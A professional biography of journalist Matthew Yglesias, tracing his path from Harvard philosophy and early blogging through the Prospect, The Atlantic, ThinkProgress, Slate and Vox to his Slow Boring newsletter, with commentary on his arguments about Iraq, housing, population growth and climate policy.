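# Matthew Yglesias: a professional biography, from Harvard philosophy to Vox and Slow Boring

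## Philosophy, blogging and magazine work, to 2014

Matthew Yglesias (born in New York in 1981) is an American journalist who writes about economics and politics. He started a blog as a Harvard undergraduate in 2002, worked for four employers over the next twelve years, co-founded the news site Vox in 2014, and since November 2020 has written Slow Boring, a subscription newsletter on politics and policy. He came to artificial intelligence as a generalist with no technical training, and his audience includes many people who work in Washington, so his career is one example of how the subject reaches people who make policy. He was still new to the subject and rather frustrated when he gave an interview to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Matthew Yglesias on avoiding the pundit's fallacy* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). He had asked people who worry about AI what they wanted him to say about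 it, and found their answers "fairly fuzzy".

### Philosophy at Harvard

In *Philosophical pragmatism as a way of life*, Yglesias (2025) recalled that a high-school physics teacher, bugged by his questions, told him to take philosophy classes in college. At Harvard he took the introductory course taught by Kwame Anthony Appiah, who now writes the "Ethicist" column in The New York Times. He loved it, majored in philosophy, and read academic books that no course had assigned. His favourite author was W.V.O. Quine, the Harvard logician who held that people test their beliefs against experience as a connected web, not one by one, and that any belief can be revised. Quine's legacy was still prominent in the department, but Yglesias had the impression that the faculty thought little of his ideas.

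Quine led him to Richard Rorty. In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty attacked the idea that the mind mirrors the world more or less accurately and that philosophers have a special job of certifying the reflections. Yglesias's blunter summary is that it isn't a great idea to spend your time doing real philosophy. He grants that this is a slightly paradoxical thing for a philosophy professor to believe, and that some of Rorty's later work is "a little weird". Still, Wittgenstein had written of showing the fly the way out of the bottle, and Yglesias credits Rorty with getting him out, meaning out of the wish to find foundations for certain questions before saying anything useful about them.

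Instead of seeking foundations, Yglesias judges a concept by asking "What work does it do?", which is what he means by philosophical pragmatism. His main example is "systemic racism", a phrase Hillary Clinton used in a major speech in 2016. He allows that it may be as valid a way of looking at the world as any other, but says its purpose is to bring about better outcomes for African Americans. He then mentions indications that people who hear that the criminal justice system is biased against African Americans come to like the status quo more, and that talk of white privilege makes people less sympathetic to the poor. On that evidence, the concept doesn't achieve its purpose, and he would rather not use it. He treats "genocide" similarly. He says the legal distinction between ethnic mass killing and other mass killing owes a lot to Soviet negotiators who wanted a text that would condemn Hitler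 but not Stalin, so it is fair to ask whether the distinction is useful.

The test is not entirely neutral, because someone has to decide what a concept is for before anyone can check whether it works. A sociologist might reply that "systemic racism" is meant to describe how institutions behave, which would make its effect on voters irrelevant. The test also requires good evidence, and Yglesias names no studies. He does not apply the test to everything. He thinks a carbon tax offset by lower taxes on work and investment would indisputably be a good idea, and that campaigning on one would just as clearly be politically toxic. He is mostly a pragmatist about categories and vocabulary, but on economic questions he regards as technical, he is willing to say that there is a right answer.

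Yglesias gave this account in his forties, so it is better evidence of how he thinks now than of how he thought at 21. Outside class he edited The Harvard Independent, a student newspaper, and he interned for Senator Chuck Schumer for part of 2001. He graduated magna cum laude in 2003.

### The blog and the Iraq war

By then he had been blogging for over a year. A political blog in 2002 was a personal web page with the newest entry at the top. Its author typically quoted a newspaper article or another blog, linked to it, and said what was wrong with it, often several times a day and with no editor. In Talking Points Memo's *What Made Blogging Different*, the founding editor of the gossip site Gawker remembers the early 2000s as blogging's heyday, before media companies absorbed the popular blogs and social media took over much of the rest.

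Blogging cost almost nothing, and a blogger could get noticed with only a few readers if they were the right people. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The boy in the bubble* (2012), the journalist Matt Welch describes the young liberal bloggers of the Bush years as, in effect, political columnists without a mainstream platform. Ezra Klein, whom Yglesias got to know through blogging, told Welch that his own early blog had about thirty readers a day, including Joe Trippi, the strategist behind Howard Dean's presidential campaign. Yglesias was well known in this small world before he graduated. Welch, one of the first to praise his blog, recommended him to The American Prospect, a liberal magazine in Washington, which hired him in 2003. Other bloggers nicknamed Yglesias "Big Media Matt".

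Yglesias supported the invasion of Iraq and later said he was wrong. He had supported it despite hearing opposing arguments, including at a lecture on Iraq by the philosopher Peter Singer, whose books on ethics he had read. He told Wiblin and Harris that he found the lecture impressive and a challenge to his preconceptions. He had publicly retracted his support by the spring of 2004, when Zachary Roth of the Columbia Journalism Review reported on a post in which Yglesias blamed vanity. Yglesias wrote that saying Bush was right to invade but was going about it the wrong way had sounded much more intelligent than chanting at an anti-war rally, but was in fact "less intelligent."

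Six years later, he criticised his support for the Iraq war again, more systematically, in ThinkProgress' *Four Reasons for a Mistake*. He had believed, as many did after Bosnia, Rwanda and Kosovo, that domestic politics made American governments too reluctant to use force abroad. He had also deferred to people he considered credible, since Tony Blair and most of the leading Democrats on national security backed the war. Finally, he had reasoned that Bush would suffer disastrous political damage if he invaded to stop a nuclear weapons programme and none turned up. Because presidents see secret intelligence, it had seemed "nutty" to suppose that the administration was telling a lie so easy to expose afterwards.

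The remaining reason was *The Threatening Storm*, a book by the former CIA analyst Kenneth Pollack. Yglesias came to think its structure was badly flawed. In his paraphrase, Pollack showed that if the United States invaded and a pony turned up, the result would be better than the alternatives, and concluded that it should invade. Such an argument compares the best version of one option with realistic versions of the others, without considering how likely the best version is.

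He said a fifth, less flattering reason lay beneath the other four. He was 21 and "kind of a jerk", and on a college campus, supporting the war let him pose as a free-thinking dissident while siding with the country's power elite. He concluded that, beyond Iraq, he had misjudged who deserves to be taken seriously and when. This account is easier to believe because it fits what he wrote in 2004, when he had no need of a polished story about himself. He does claim some credit for timing, saying he knew something was badly wrong once Bush, Blair and the Spanish prime minister José María Aznar cut the weapons inspections short. He is still puzzled that most other supporters took until 2005 or 2006 to turn against the war.

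The war also changed how he thought about helping foreigners. The intervention in Kosovo in the late 1990s had persuaded him that American force could do enormous good. After Iraq, he began to ask what else the same money could buy. He told Wiblin and Harris that there turned out to be "radically cheaper ways" of helping people in need, such as insecticide-treated bed nets.

### The Prospect, The Atlantic and *Heads in the Sand*

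Yglesias was first a writing fellow and then a staff writer at The American Prospect, and he posted regularly on TAPPED, the magazine's group blog. Adrian Arroyo, in *Policy Outcomes and Political Dysfunction*, an interview from a few years later, also lists him as a former associate editor at Talking Points Memo, a liberal politics site. In *The regrettable death of the Slatepitch*, a 2022 Slow Boring post, Yglesias recalls that he used to describe the Prospect as left of The New Republic, right of The Nation and rooted in the labour movement, and people in the trade knew exactly what he meant. He calls these magazines "flagrantly closed-minded", partly as praise. An article on the Bush administration's supposed plans for a war with Iran could run in the Prospect but not in The New Republic. An editor who turned it down was protecting a point of view, and the writer could take it elsewhere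 without a quarrel.

Foreign policy was his main subject in this period. In 2006 he coined the "Green Lantern Theory of Geopolitics", after the comic-book hero whose ring can do anything its wearer has the will to do. Outside the Beltway's *Matt Yglesias’ Return to His Roots* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that many people seem to think American military power works like this ring, with willpower as its only limit. He added that no evidence can count against the theory, because its believers blame every failure of force on a lack of will, and so treat trouble in Iraq and Afghanistan as a reason for new wars.

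He moved to The Atlantic as a staff writer in June 2007 and took his blog to the magazine's website. In *Big Media Matt*, a farewell on the Prospect's site, Klein joked that his friend had gone over to the "mainstream magazine" side and thanked him for being the first person to link to one of Klein's posts.

Wiley published his first book, *Heads in the Sand*, in April 2008. In it he argued the two claims of its subtitle, that Republicans had made a mess of foreign policy and that foreign policy had made a mess of the Democrats. Yglesias held that after the attacks of September 2001 Republicans had replaced liberal internationalism, the tradition of working through alliances, treaties and bodies such as the United Nations, with unilateral force. Too many Democrats were afraid of looking weak, he argued, so instead of defending that tradition they either changed the subject to health care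 and jobs or endorsed the hawkish goal and criticised how Bush pursued it. This left voters who wanted a different policy with no one to support, while hawkish voters already had the Republicans. He advised Democrats to argue openly for liberal internationalism because it had served American security well. He had admitted in 2004 that he too had accepted the war while criticising its execution, and the book examines Pollack's case for invasion at some length.

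Andrew Sullivan, another Atlantic blogger, had meanwhile created the Yglesias Award on his blog, The Dish, for writers and politicians who "actually criticize their own side" and risk something by saying what they believe. He was already naming nominees two years before the book (Sullivan, 2006, *Yglesias Award Nominee*). But in a post preserved by the Washington Examiner, *Yglesias Award Nominee* (2008), another blogger complained of never having seen Yglesias write anything "even vaguely risky" until he defended John McCain against a liberal group's attack advertisement.

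### ThinkProgress

In July 2008 Yglesias announced that he was leaving The Atlantic for the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party. He would blog at ThinkProgress, which was run by the think tank's political arm. Garber (2008), in *Yglesias*, quoted his reasons: he missed the collegiality of working with "like-minded colleagues on a shared enterprise", he thought he could advance the organisation's mission, and it had made him an attractive offer. He had no complaint against The Atlantic. Sullivan (2008), in *Yglesias Moves On*, thought he wanted more commitment to his causes than an independent journalist can have. According to the Center for American Progress Action Fund's *Matthew Yglesias to Join ThinkProgress and the Center for American Progress Action*, his title was Senior Editor and the job included "other communications roles". He started in August.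 According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Eight Days A Week* (2008), Ta-Nehisi Coates, who had earlier filled in on Yglesias's Atlantic blog for no pay, replaced him at the magazine.

In July, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan had doubted that a blogger could stay independent inside an organisation with a political programme, and by December he had an example. Yglesias had called the domestic agenda of Third Way, a centrist Democratic group, "hyper-timid incrementalist bullshit". That night Jennifer Palmieri, the acting head of the Action Fund, posted a note about Third Way on his blog, under her own name, telling readers that his views were his own. Nyhan (2008), in *Save Matthew Yglesias from CAP!*, took this as confirmation of his warning. It was one incident, and Yglesias stayed for nearly three more years. But no magazine editor would have needed to placate Third Way, and Yglesias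 had accepted that kind of constraint when he chose to join a shared political enterprise instead of a magazine.

Yglesias's best-known coinage, the "pundit's fallacy", dates from his ThinkProgress years or earlier. The Non Sequitur's *The Pundit's Fallacy* quotes his 2010 definition of it as the belief that a politician could become more popular by doing what the pundit wants on the merits. The phrase may be some years older, since James Joyner seems to have used it as the title of a post, *Pundit's Fallacy*, about Yglesias and the columnist Thomas Friedman soon after the 2004 election. Yglesias was still applying the idea in 2022, when he told Wiblin and Harris that working politicians probably know more about public opinion than their critics do, so a politician who avoids a cause has most likely seen the polling. The same kind of inference from incentives had misled him about Iraq, but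 it is better supported here because candidates pay for private polls and lose their jobs if they misread them.

### Slate, rent and Bangladesh

Yglesias left for Slate in November 2011 to become the business and economics correspondent for its Moneybox column. He had read the online magazine for years, and in Slow Boring he wrote that he loved every minute of the job. Slate's editors liked articles that argued against widely held assumptions, and when someone said something odd over lunch, they encouraged them to write it up. Twitter users made a game of inventing such "Slatepitches". In 2013 Yglesias wrote a case against eating outdoors, which drew denunciations but also many emails from people who agreed. During the 2012 campaign he argued that the economy would probably grow faster if Mitt Romney won, because liberals were right that Republicans in Congress were sabotaging it under Obama.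 He thinks neither a liberal nor a conservative magazine would have printed that argument, since liberal editors would have rejected its conclusion and conservative editors its premise.

In March 2012, Yglesias published his second book, *The Rent Is Too Damn High*, a short work on housing whose title borrows the slogan of Jimmy McMillan, a perennial New York candidate. He argued that homes in prosperous American cities cost so much largely because local rules forbid building more of them. Zoning codes reserve most residential land for detached houses, cap building heights, set minimum lot sizes, and require parking, which takes up room and money.

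Suppose a city has 100,000 homes, and new hiring there raises the number of households that want to live in it to 110,000. If builders are free to respond, rents rise at first, which makes new flats profitable, and construction continues until rents fall back to roughly the cost of building and running one more flat. If the rules keep the number of homes at 100,000, households bid against one another until 10,000 of them give up. Rents then stay high, with everyone who remains paying roughly what it took to outbid the last household to leave. The extra money goes to landowners. The households that gave up move to cheaper places, where wages are usually lower too, or commute from a distance, and the country produces less than it could.

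People who object to new building often say that it attracts more residents, or that new flats go to the rich. Yglesias partly answers the first objection, because he thinks extra residents are mostly a benefit. In *Matt Yglesias on Why the Population is Too Damn Low*, a 2020 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen told him that his work assumes increasing returns to scale, meaning that the gains from living near one another usually outweigh the crowding. Cowen said the rent book fits this view, and Yglesias agreed. This complicates the promise of lower rents in the book's title. If density makes a city more productive, more people will want to live there, so rents may fall by less than the simple story suggests even while residents grow richer. On the second objection, supporters of building reply that a well-off tenant who takes a new flat isn't bidding for an old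 one. That is true, but it can be slow to help poor tenants. Yglesias admitted to Cowen that his tastes don't quite match his theory. He grew up in Manhattan, doesn't like it that much, and prefers somewhere smaller. In a Washington Post profile that Outside the Beltway quotes, Klein credits him with a "huge, singular effect" on the housing debate, and thinks the effect is hard to see now only because so many people have come round to his views.

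The worst row of Yglesias's time at Slate began on 24 April 2013, when Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka in Bangladesh, collapsed. It killed more than 1,100 people, but the full toll was not yet known, and Corey Robin (2013) revised his figure four times, from almost 200 to over 650, in *Would It Not Be Easier for Matt Yglesias to Dissolve the Bangladeshi*. Erik Loomis recounts in *Why 170-Year-Old Logic Won’t Ensure Workplace Safety* that he provoked Yglesias by calling for American corporations to meet American labour standards wherever they put their plants, including through subcontractors. Yglesias answered the same day with a post of under 400 words, in which he at first mistook the collapse for a fire.

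He made a textbook argument: "While having a safe job is good, money is also good." In the United States, dangerous work such as fishing, logging and trucking pays more than other working-class jobs because people want compensation for the risk. Bangladeshis are much poorer, so they have good reason, individually or as a country, to accept more danger for more income. He argued that American rules would needlessly impoverish Bangladeshis, Bangladeshi rules would be too weak for Americans, and a compromise would suit nobody. He concluded that the system of different rules for different countries was "working fine", a line that Time quoted in an article excerpted in the Center for Global Development's *CGD in the News*.

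Rescuers were still pulling bodies from the rubble of Rana Plaza when Yglesias's post appeared. A critic at the Columbia Journalism Review called it "one of the most repugnant pieces" he had seen in some time. Kishwer Vikaas reported in *Different Places Have Different Safety Rules So It’s Okay If Poor, Brown*, a line-by-line parody, that the post had first run under the headline "Foreign Factories Should be More Dangerous", though no other critic cited here mentions that headline. Maha Rafi Atal wrote in The Guardian that he was confusing the cost of a life with the cost of living. The strongest objection to the argument itself concerned consent. Higher pay for dangerous work reflects a worker's choice only if the worker knows the danger and can refuse the work. Cracks had opened in the Rana Plaza building the day before it collapsed, and managers ordered people back inside.

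Yglesias replied two days later in Slate's *Some Further Thoughts on Bangladesh* (2013). He admitted at the start that he was mostly annoyed, then called the collapse a criminal disaster under Bangladesh's existing laws. He said those responsible should be punished and asked for a government less beholden to factory owners. He stood by his view that rich countries should have stricter rules than poor ones, but conceded that when everyone misreads a writer, the writer may have "miswritten". He said he had wanted to discuss regulation in general, while his readers wanted to discuss a breakdown of law and informed consent, and that mixing the two had done no good.

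Part of the original post holds up after the reply. If the building broke Bangladeshi law, its collapse is poor evidence that the law is too lax, and Loomis's proposal still leaves open who would bear its cost. The "working fine" sentence mostly doesn't hold up, because a country that doesn't enforce its own rules isn't choosing a lower standard of safety in the way Yglesias had described. He ended the reply with immigration and climate change, where he thought American debate gave foreigners no moral weight, and wrote that Americans could do more to "open our doors". He stayed at Slate until February 2014.

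## Vox, 2014 to 2020

Yglesias left Slate at the end of February 2014 to start a news site with his friend Ezra Klein and Melissa Bell, both of The Washington Post. Slate's editor, David Plotz, told his staff in a memo printed by HuffPost that hardly anyone at Slate wrote as much as Yglesias. He joked that Yglesias was the second Moneybox columnist in a row he had lost to Klein.

Klein had run Wonkblog, the Post's policy blog, and had asked the paper's management to fund a new publication. They declined, so he took the plan to Vox Media, which already owned the technology site The Verge and the sports network SB Nation. Dylan Matthews of the Post joined too, according to American Journalism Review's *Ezra Klein Promises ‘Context’ With New Publication* (2014).

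### Writing for the archive

The founders thought journalists cared too much about what was new. In a statement quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Ezra Klein and Matt Yglesias to Launch New Venture*, Klein said that he, Bell and Yglesias had been asking since early 2013 why the internet hadn't made the news better at supplying context. Newspapers have limited space, so their editors print the latest events and leave out most of the background. Websites have room for both, but newsrooms had adopted software built around newspapers' focus on new events. Greg Marx described having this problem as a reader in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Vox.com is going to be a great test of Ezra Klein’s critique* (2014). He kept starting articles about the protests in Thailand but never finished one, because he couldn't work out why people were protesting.

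Andrew Beaujon (2014), a media reporter at the Poynter Institute, quoted Yglesias in March, when the founders announced the name Vox. Yglesias said that digital articles "at least in principle last forever", but he didn't think people were writing them with that in mind. An article explaining what a bill does can serve readers until the law changes, as long as someone keeps it correct, while a report that a committee voted yesterday is nearly useless in a month.

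Vox went live on the night of 6 April 2014. Its main device was the "card stack", a set of short pages, modelled on a student's index cards, that each covered one question about a subject in the news. Writers highlighted certain phrases in yellow, and readers could click on one to open the card that explained it. One stack could serve any number of articles, so a reporter with fresh news about Obamacare didn't have to explain the law again. The founders had worked for Vox Media for less than 65 days. They admitted in their welcome post, excerpted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, that their ideas were untested, and said the quickest way to learn was to publish.

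Vox's staff had to keep the cards up to date. In about two weeks they changed five cards on Ukraine and added another, according to Nieman Lab's *Why Vox (and other news orgs) could use a librarian* (2014). When asked how Vox would keep up, Bell said she was "drowning right now". By June there were 81 stacks. Marx had also doubted that people who found the news confusing would read 26 cards on Obamacare.

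Yglesias, the site's executive editor, tried an approach that took less work, having the staff update and rerun some of the more than 7,000 articles Vox had published in 2014. He reported in January 2015 that nobody seemed to notice, and that some people shared pieces they had shared the first time. He then asked everyone on the staff to refresh at least one article a week. This supports his claim that articles can outlast the day, at least on subjects that change slowly. Digiday picked out one refreshed article, a list of ten tips for faster home wifi, first published in December 2014 and reposted the following July. The list was useful, but it fell short of Yglesias's stated goal, which he had described to Beaujon as building "the single greatest resource available" for understanding the news.

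Klein gave up on the larger hope for the card stacks in August 2016. He said on his podcast that they had once taken up about 75 percent of the founders' thinking but were "not going to change the whole game". Digiday's *Two years in, Vox.com reconsiders its ‘card stacks’* also reports Bell's explanation that publishers were finding audiences two to four times larger on other companies' platforms than on their own sites. She said the founders might never have built a website if they had understood this, though she later called that "a bit hyperbolic".

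### The Weeds, and Vox's critics

Yglesias, a Vox co-founder, later gave up the job of executive editor, and by 2020 he was a senior correspondent with no management duties. He also co-hosted The Weeds, a podcast on the details of public policy that he started with Klein and the health reporter Sarah Kliff. Its publicity listed health care, economics and zoning among its topics. In *What I've learned on Substack* (Slow Boring, 2024), he recalled that "the suits" used to suggest more interesting topics and more famous guests. He agreed that this was a better idea for a podcast, but said that many people were already doing it. He thought a show could do better by doing something unusual competently and attracting a large share of a small audience.

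Yglesias summarized his lessons as a founder in the subtitle of *What I learned co-founding Vox* (2022): talent is scarce, training is hard, and competitors are smarter than one would like. Vox's first year supports the point about training. The sports site Deadspin listed 48 botched stories from 2014, including one that said a road bridge connected the West Bank and Gaza. Deadspin writer Kevin Draper thought the cause was structural, because Vox's young staff might know one or two subjects well but had to sound authoritative about many.

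Nathan J. Robinson, editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, repeated that list in its 2016 article *Explaining It All To You*, which also heaped abuse on Yglesias. His more serious charge was that Vox's writers treated disagreements about values as if expertise could settle them. A chart may show that Obamacare reduced the number of uninsured people, but someone who thinks it coercive to make people buy insurance can accept every figure on the chart and still oppose the law. Robinson also cited the critic Fredrik deBoer on a Vox calculator from the 2016 primaries, which made Bernie Sanders look as if he simply wanted to take people's money because it showed households what each candidate's plans would cost them in taxes but not what the plans would save them elsewhere.

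Klein answered Robinson in a 2019 interview, which Current Affairs published as *A Very Nice and Polite Argument with Ezra Klein* (2020). By then Robinson agreed that his essay had been unfair. But Klein mostly answered a different accusation, that policy writers have no idea what kind of society they want. He said he wanted health care like France's, a guaranteed standard of living, much more immigration, and a political system in which majorities get their way. He also wanted to improve people's lives immediately, which usually meant accepting a compromise.

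None of that justifies the calculator. A better defence is that most political choices depend on facts as well as values, and a writer with opinions can still report the facts honestly. An opponent of the insurance mandate may well want to know how many people it covers. Vox's writers also didn't hide their opinions very well, and Robinson himself complained about how bluntly judgmental their headlines were. The defence fails when the writer's choice of what to count determines the conclusion, as it did when Vox counted the taxes and left out the savings. Yglesias likes to ask what purpose a concept serves, which is a good question to ask about the calculator.

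### *One Billion Americans*

Yglesias published his third book, *One Billion Americans*, in September 2020, while he was still at Vox. In it, he proposed increasing the US population from about 330 million to one billion. Stratechery's *The Idea Adoption Curve* quotes his admission that this was "a radical suggestion", well outside ordinary political argument.

His main reason for wanting a billion Americans was competition with China. According to Axios' *The argument for a billion Americans* (2020), he started from the broad bipartisan agreement that China was challenging America's position and that America should want to stay the greatest nation on earth. China has about 1.4 billion people, so it can match America's total output once its output per person reaches roughly 24 percent of the American level. If there were a billion Americans, it would have to reach about 71 percent. Americans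 could bring about that population growth themselves. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *The Emptiness of Matthew Yglesias’s Biggest Idea*, Yglesias allowed that China and India might "stumble and fail", but called it "hideously immoral" to make that the aim of American policy.

Yglesias's book explains how to stay ahead of China better than it explains why that matters. The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Book review*, was sympathetic to the project but thought Yglesias needed another book to explain why competing with China was worthwhile. Smith had his own reasons, such as the threat to Taiwan's freedom, and was surprised that Yglesias left them out.

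Yglesias used density figures to answer people who think the country is full. In a New York magazine article, whose opening appears in Magzter's *Modest Proposals*, he gave the United States about 93 people per square mile, against 976 in Belgium and 1,337 in South Korea. If all the new people lived in the 48 contiguous states, he wrote, those states would be about as dense as France and less than half as dense as Germany. The comparison with France is about right. The one with Germany looks slightly off, since a billion people on just under 3 million square miles of land makes about 340 per square mile and Germany has around 600, but this hardly matters to his case. He also said the country would still have more fresh water per person than Spain, Britain or Germany, according to UNC Charlotte Urban Institute's *Why not 1 billion Americans — or 3 million Charlotteans?*

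The extra people would come from births and immigration. Yglesias told Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that his thinking had changed when he learned that Americans still wanted about 2.5 children on average but were having about 1.7. strategy+business' *A billion points of light* reports that he proposed a child benefit like Canada's, paid parental leave and a twelve-month school year. He wanted family benefits to reach the middle class too, because a couple earning $140,000 also consider how another child would affect their standard of living. He asked readers to see immigration as a strategy for national growth rather than as kindness to strangers. The newcomers would need housing, so he returned to his old argument for letting people build.

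Most of the growth would have to come from immigration. Tripling the population over eighty years requires growth of about 1.4 percent a year, roughly double the rate of the 2010s. Even if Americans had all the children they say they want, births would add perhaps 0.6 percent a year. The remaining 0.8 percent would require about 2.6 million immigrants a year at first, and more as the population grew.

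Cowen's objection was about government. Many of the new arrivals would want to live in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago, and he asked Yglesias to imagine a New York of 70 million people with a mayor, a city council and a police force bigger than most armies. If growth wrecked those cities, the country would stop well short of a billion. Yglesias conceded a fair amount, and he wasn't confident that New York's politicians could handle even the budget shortfall left by the pandemic. But he thought bad government limits a city's growth long before space or crowding does. He pointed to Tokyo, where rules that make it easy to add homes have kept the city growing while Japan shrinks. He also expected many newcomers to choose places like Atlanta, Dallas and Houston, as Americans were already doing.

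That is a decent answer about where people would live, but Yglesias was less sure whether voters would let them in. He agreed with Cowen that loud talk of open borders can provoke a backlash that closes the country, and said the problem required "wise political leadership". His plan needs such leadership for decades, and he didn't say how to get it.

### Leaving Vox

In 2019, Robinson suggested to Klein that Vox had moved to the left. Klein replied that the whole conversation had moved left, and that Vox had probably moved somewhat with it. Robinson even thought Yglesias seemed to be drifting towards Sanders. By late 2020, however, Yglesias was one of the site's relative moderates, and his disagreements with colleagues had become public.

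The best-known of these began in July 2020, when Harper's Magazine published an open letter, signed by Yglesias, that defended free expression and opposed what its supporters called cancel culture. The letter was mildly worded, but many people on the left said it gave cover to racists and to people hostile to transgender people, and several Vox writers criticised it in print. A transgender colleague complained that his signature made for a hostile work environment, according to James Joyner's paraphrase in Outside the Beltway's *Matt Yglesias Leaving Vox for Substack*. She did not ask Vox to punish him.

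Her complaint didn't depend on Yglesias having said anything against her. He had co-founded the company she worked for, so if the letter did give cover to people hostile to her, his signature carried more weight than a junior writer's would have. A defender could reply that he had endorsed a general statement about open debate, and that an employee should be free to do so no matter who else agrees with it. According to Joyner, Klein told the staff to stop fighting about it in public, then posted something that looked like a dig at Yglesias and denied that it was one. Yglesias deleted a series of tweets on the subject.

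On 13 November he announced that it was his last day. He wrote that he loved Vox but that there was "an inherent tension" between being a co-founder and wanting to be a "fiercely independent and at times contentious voice". He also missed blogging, and Vox was not a blog. He told Conor Friedersdorf of The Atlantic that his managers had wanted him to sound "restrained, institutional, statesmanlike", partly because he was a founder. The Center for American Progress had also worried, when it employed him, that people would take his opinions for its own. Vox found it harder to disown him because he had helped to start it, even though he had no authority over it.

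Yglesias also had a political reason. He told Friedersdorf that young graduates in big cities set the tone of digital journalism, and that older people and working-class people of every race often didn't share their outlook. He thought some fashionable positions, such as abolishing or defunding the police, were wrong and drove voters away from the Democrats. He may have been right, but his own "pundit's fallacy" is a reason for caution, because it was convenient for him to believe that the views he disliked were also unpopular.

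In 2024 he wrote that disputes about race and crime had "loomed very large" in the conflicts that led him to leave, so the Harper's letter looks more like one episode in a longer quarrel than the cause of his departure. He also acknowledged that many writers who started newsletters around then, including him, had advertised themselves by complaining about the media's leftward drift. His account of why he left was therefore partly self-promotion, though he had much less need to promote himself by the time he made the remark about race and crime.

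Money may also have mattered. Stratechery, a newsletter on the technology business, pointed out that Vox depended on advertising, which rewards a site for explaining familiar ideas to as many people as possible. Subscribers will pay for more unusual ideas, such as Yglesias's plan to triple the population. Klein left for The New York Times at about the same time, so Vox lost two of its founders within weeks. Yglesias stayed on for a while as a host of The Weeds and discussed artificial intelligence in a 2021 episode.

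## Slow Boring, from 2020

Yglesias started Slow Boring on 13 November 2020, the day he announced he was leaving Vox. He took the name from "Politics as a Vocation", a 1919 lecture in which the German sociologist Max Weber called politics "a strong and slow boring of hard boards", using "boring" to mean drilling. Weber thought the work took both passion and perspective. On the Slow Boring "About" page, Yglesias writes that a better world is possible, but that getting there takes pragmatism and difficult conversations that "don't always flatter our biases".

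He publishes at least four columns a week and a mailbag on Fridays. Readers on the free list get one or two articles a week. Paying subscribers get everything, including the archive and the right to comment, and teachers, students and government employees can ask for a discount. Readers post questions in a Sunday thread, and he answers some of them in the mailbag. One thread in October 2026 drew 569 comments. That December, a reader asked how far liberals should want the state to stay neutral about what gives life meaning. Yglesias replied in *The liberal order's banal failures* (2026) that liberal politics should be fairly thin but that liberals themselves should stand for something. As an example, he said he cares more about foreigners than he expects a democratic government to, so he gives his own money away.

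### The advance and the revenue

Substack normally keeps 10 percent of what subscribers pay and passes the rest to the writer. To attract some established writers, it offered a guaranteed sum for the first year in exchange for most of that year's revenue. Yglesias took $250,000 plus 15 percent of gross subscriptions. In 2021 he had about 9,800 paying subscribers, worth around $860,000 a year, according to a report quoted in Stratechery's *Sovereign Writers and Substack*. On ordinary terms he would have kept about $775,000. Under the deal he was on track to receive about $380,000, nearly $400,000 less.

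The deal was a bad bet only in hindsight. Yglesias would have earned the same with or without it at about $333,000 in gross revenue, which at his prices meant roughly 3,800 subscribers. With 2,000 subscribers, he would have earned about $276,000 with the deal and $158,000 without it. He recalled on Slow Boring in 2024 that quitting his job had felt like a huge risk. The blogger Scott Alexander took the same kind of deal and also earned less than he would have without it, but wrote in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, that complaining would be ridiculous.

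After that the newsletter grew steadily. Yglesias told readers in November 2023 that revenue had risen by about 8 percent in the second year and a little over 15 percent in the third. He reported in *Four years of boring hard boards, slowly* (2024) that the number of paying subscribers rose by roughly 16 percent in the fourth year, and he still hadn't raised the price. In January 2023 The Washington Post put the total at 13,000 or more subscribers paying an average of $80 a year, or a little over $1 million. In Chartable's *Matt Yglesias on the election, Substack success and the great unbundling* (2024), an interviewer who had worked with him at Vox put the gross at "something like $1.4 million a year". These figures are consistent, since 13,000 subscribers growing by 15 percent a year for two years would become about 17,000, who would pay just under $1.4 million at $80 each.

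More recent figures are much vaguer. In November 2026, the newsletter directory Reletter listed *Slow Boring* as having "tens of thousands of paid subscribers", which could mean modest or substantial growth since 2024.

Of the $1.4 million that readers pay, Substack takes $140,000. Yglesias gives another 10 percent of revenue to a fund run by GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar. That leaves about $1.1 million for salaries, other costs and his own income before tax.

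The same interviewer called Slow Boring a three-person business. Yglesias's wife, Kate Crawford, edits it, and the Post called her his only gatekeeper. Halina Bennet is a staff writer who also runs the discussion threads. She gets asked how many people help Yglesias write, and she answered in *The Slow Boring process* (2025) that he writes everything himself, very quickly, and that the team rarely even helps with research.

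### Climate policy

Besides money, Yglesias had worried that his sources would stop talking to him once he had no big publication behind him. Most of them kept talking. Biden's White House didn't invite him to its Christmas parties, as Obama's had, but people still answered his emails and texts. He also learned that readers are drawn to odd subjects, such as prison management, Medicare's drug benefit, and the role of Jamaican metallurgists in the Industrial Revolution. In 2024 he wrote that choosing topics with his colleagues was probably the hardest part of the job, because on his own he would keep repeating that housing matters most and moderates win elections.

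His opinions changed most on climate policy. At Vox he was on the politics and policy team, and a separate team covered climate and science. The division was loose, but because of it he spent little or no time during the late Obama and Trump years on a dispute among Democrats over how to cut emissions.

One side, which included Obama, wanted mainly to reduce demand for fossil fuels by putting a price on carbon, funding innovation and regulating fuel use. The other side wanted to restrict supply by producing less oil and gas, and it eventually got Obama to cancel the Keystone XL pipeline. Support for restricting supply grew during Trump's first term. As a candidate, Biden promised to stop leasing federal land to oil and gas companies, but the courts blocked the plan. In spring 2020 Sarah Bloom Raskin, a former deputy Treasury secretary whom Biden later nominated to the Federal Reserve's board,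 argued that the Fed should exclude fossil fuel companies from its emergency pandemic aid. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, wouldn't adopt her proposal.

Once he was free to write about energy, the economy and elections together, Yglesias came to see the spread of this approach as "probably the central error of the contemporary progressive movement". He thinks Biden's economy would have been a huge mess if Democrats had got what they asked for. The usual economic argument is that if the United States produces less oil while Americans want as much as before, the price rises and foreign producers fill part of the gap, so emissions fall by less than American production does. Drivers blame the president for the higher price. A carbon tax also raises prices, but the government collects the money and can return it, whereas a shortage enriches whoever still has oil to sell.

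Supporters of restricting supply can reply that policies aimed at demand leak as well, because when Americans burn less oil, its price falls and other countries burn more. Yglesias's counterfactual is also weaker than he suggests. Companies could have kept drilling on leases they already held, so ending new leasing would have cut production slowly, and probably not by much in one presidential term. Refusing oil companies emergency help in 2020, when demand for fuel had collapsed, might have done more harm sooner.

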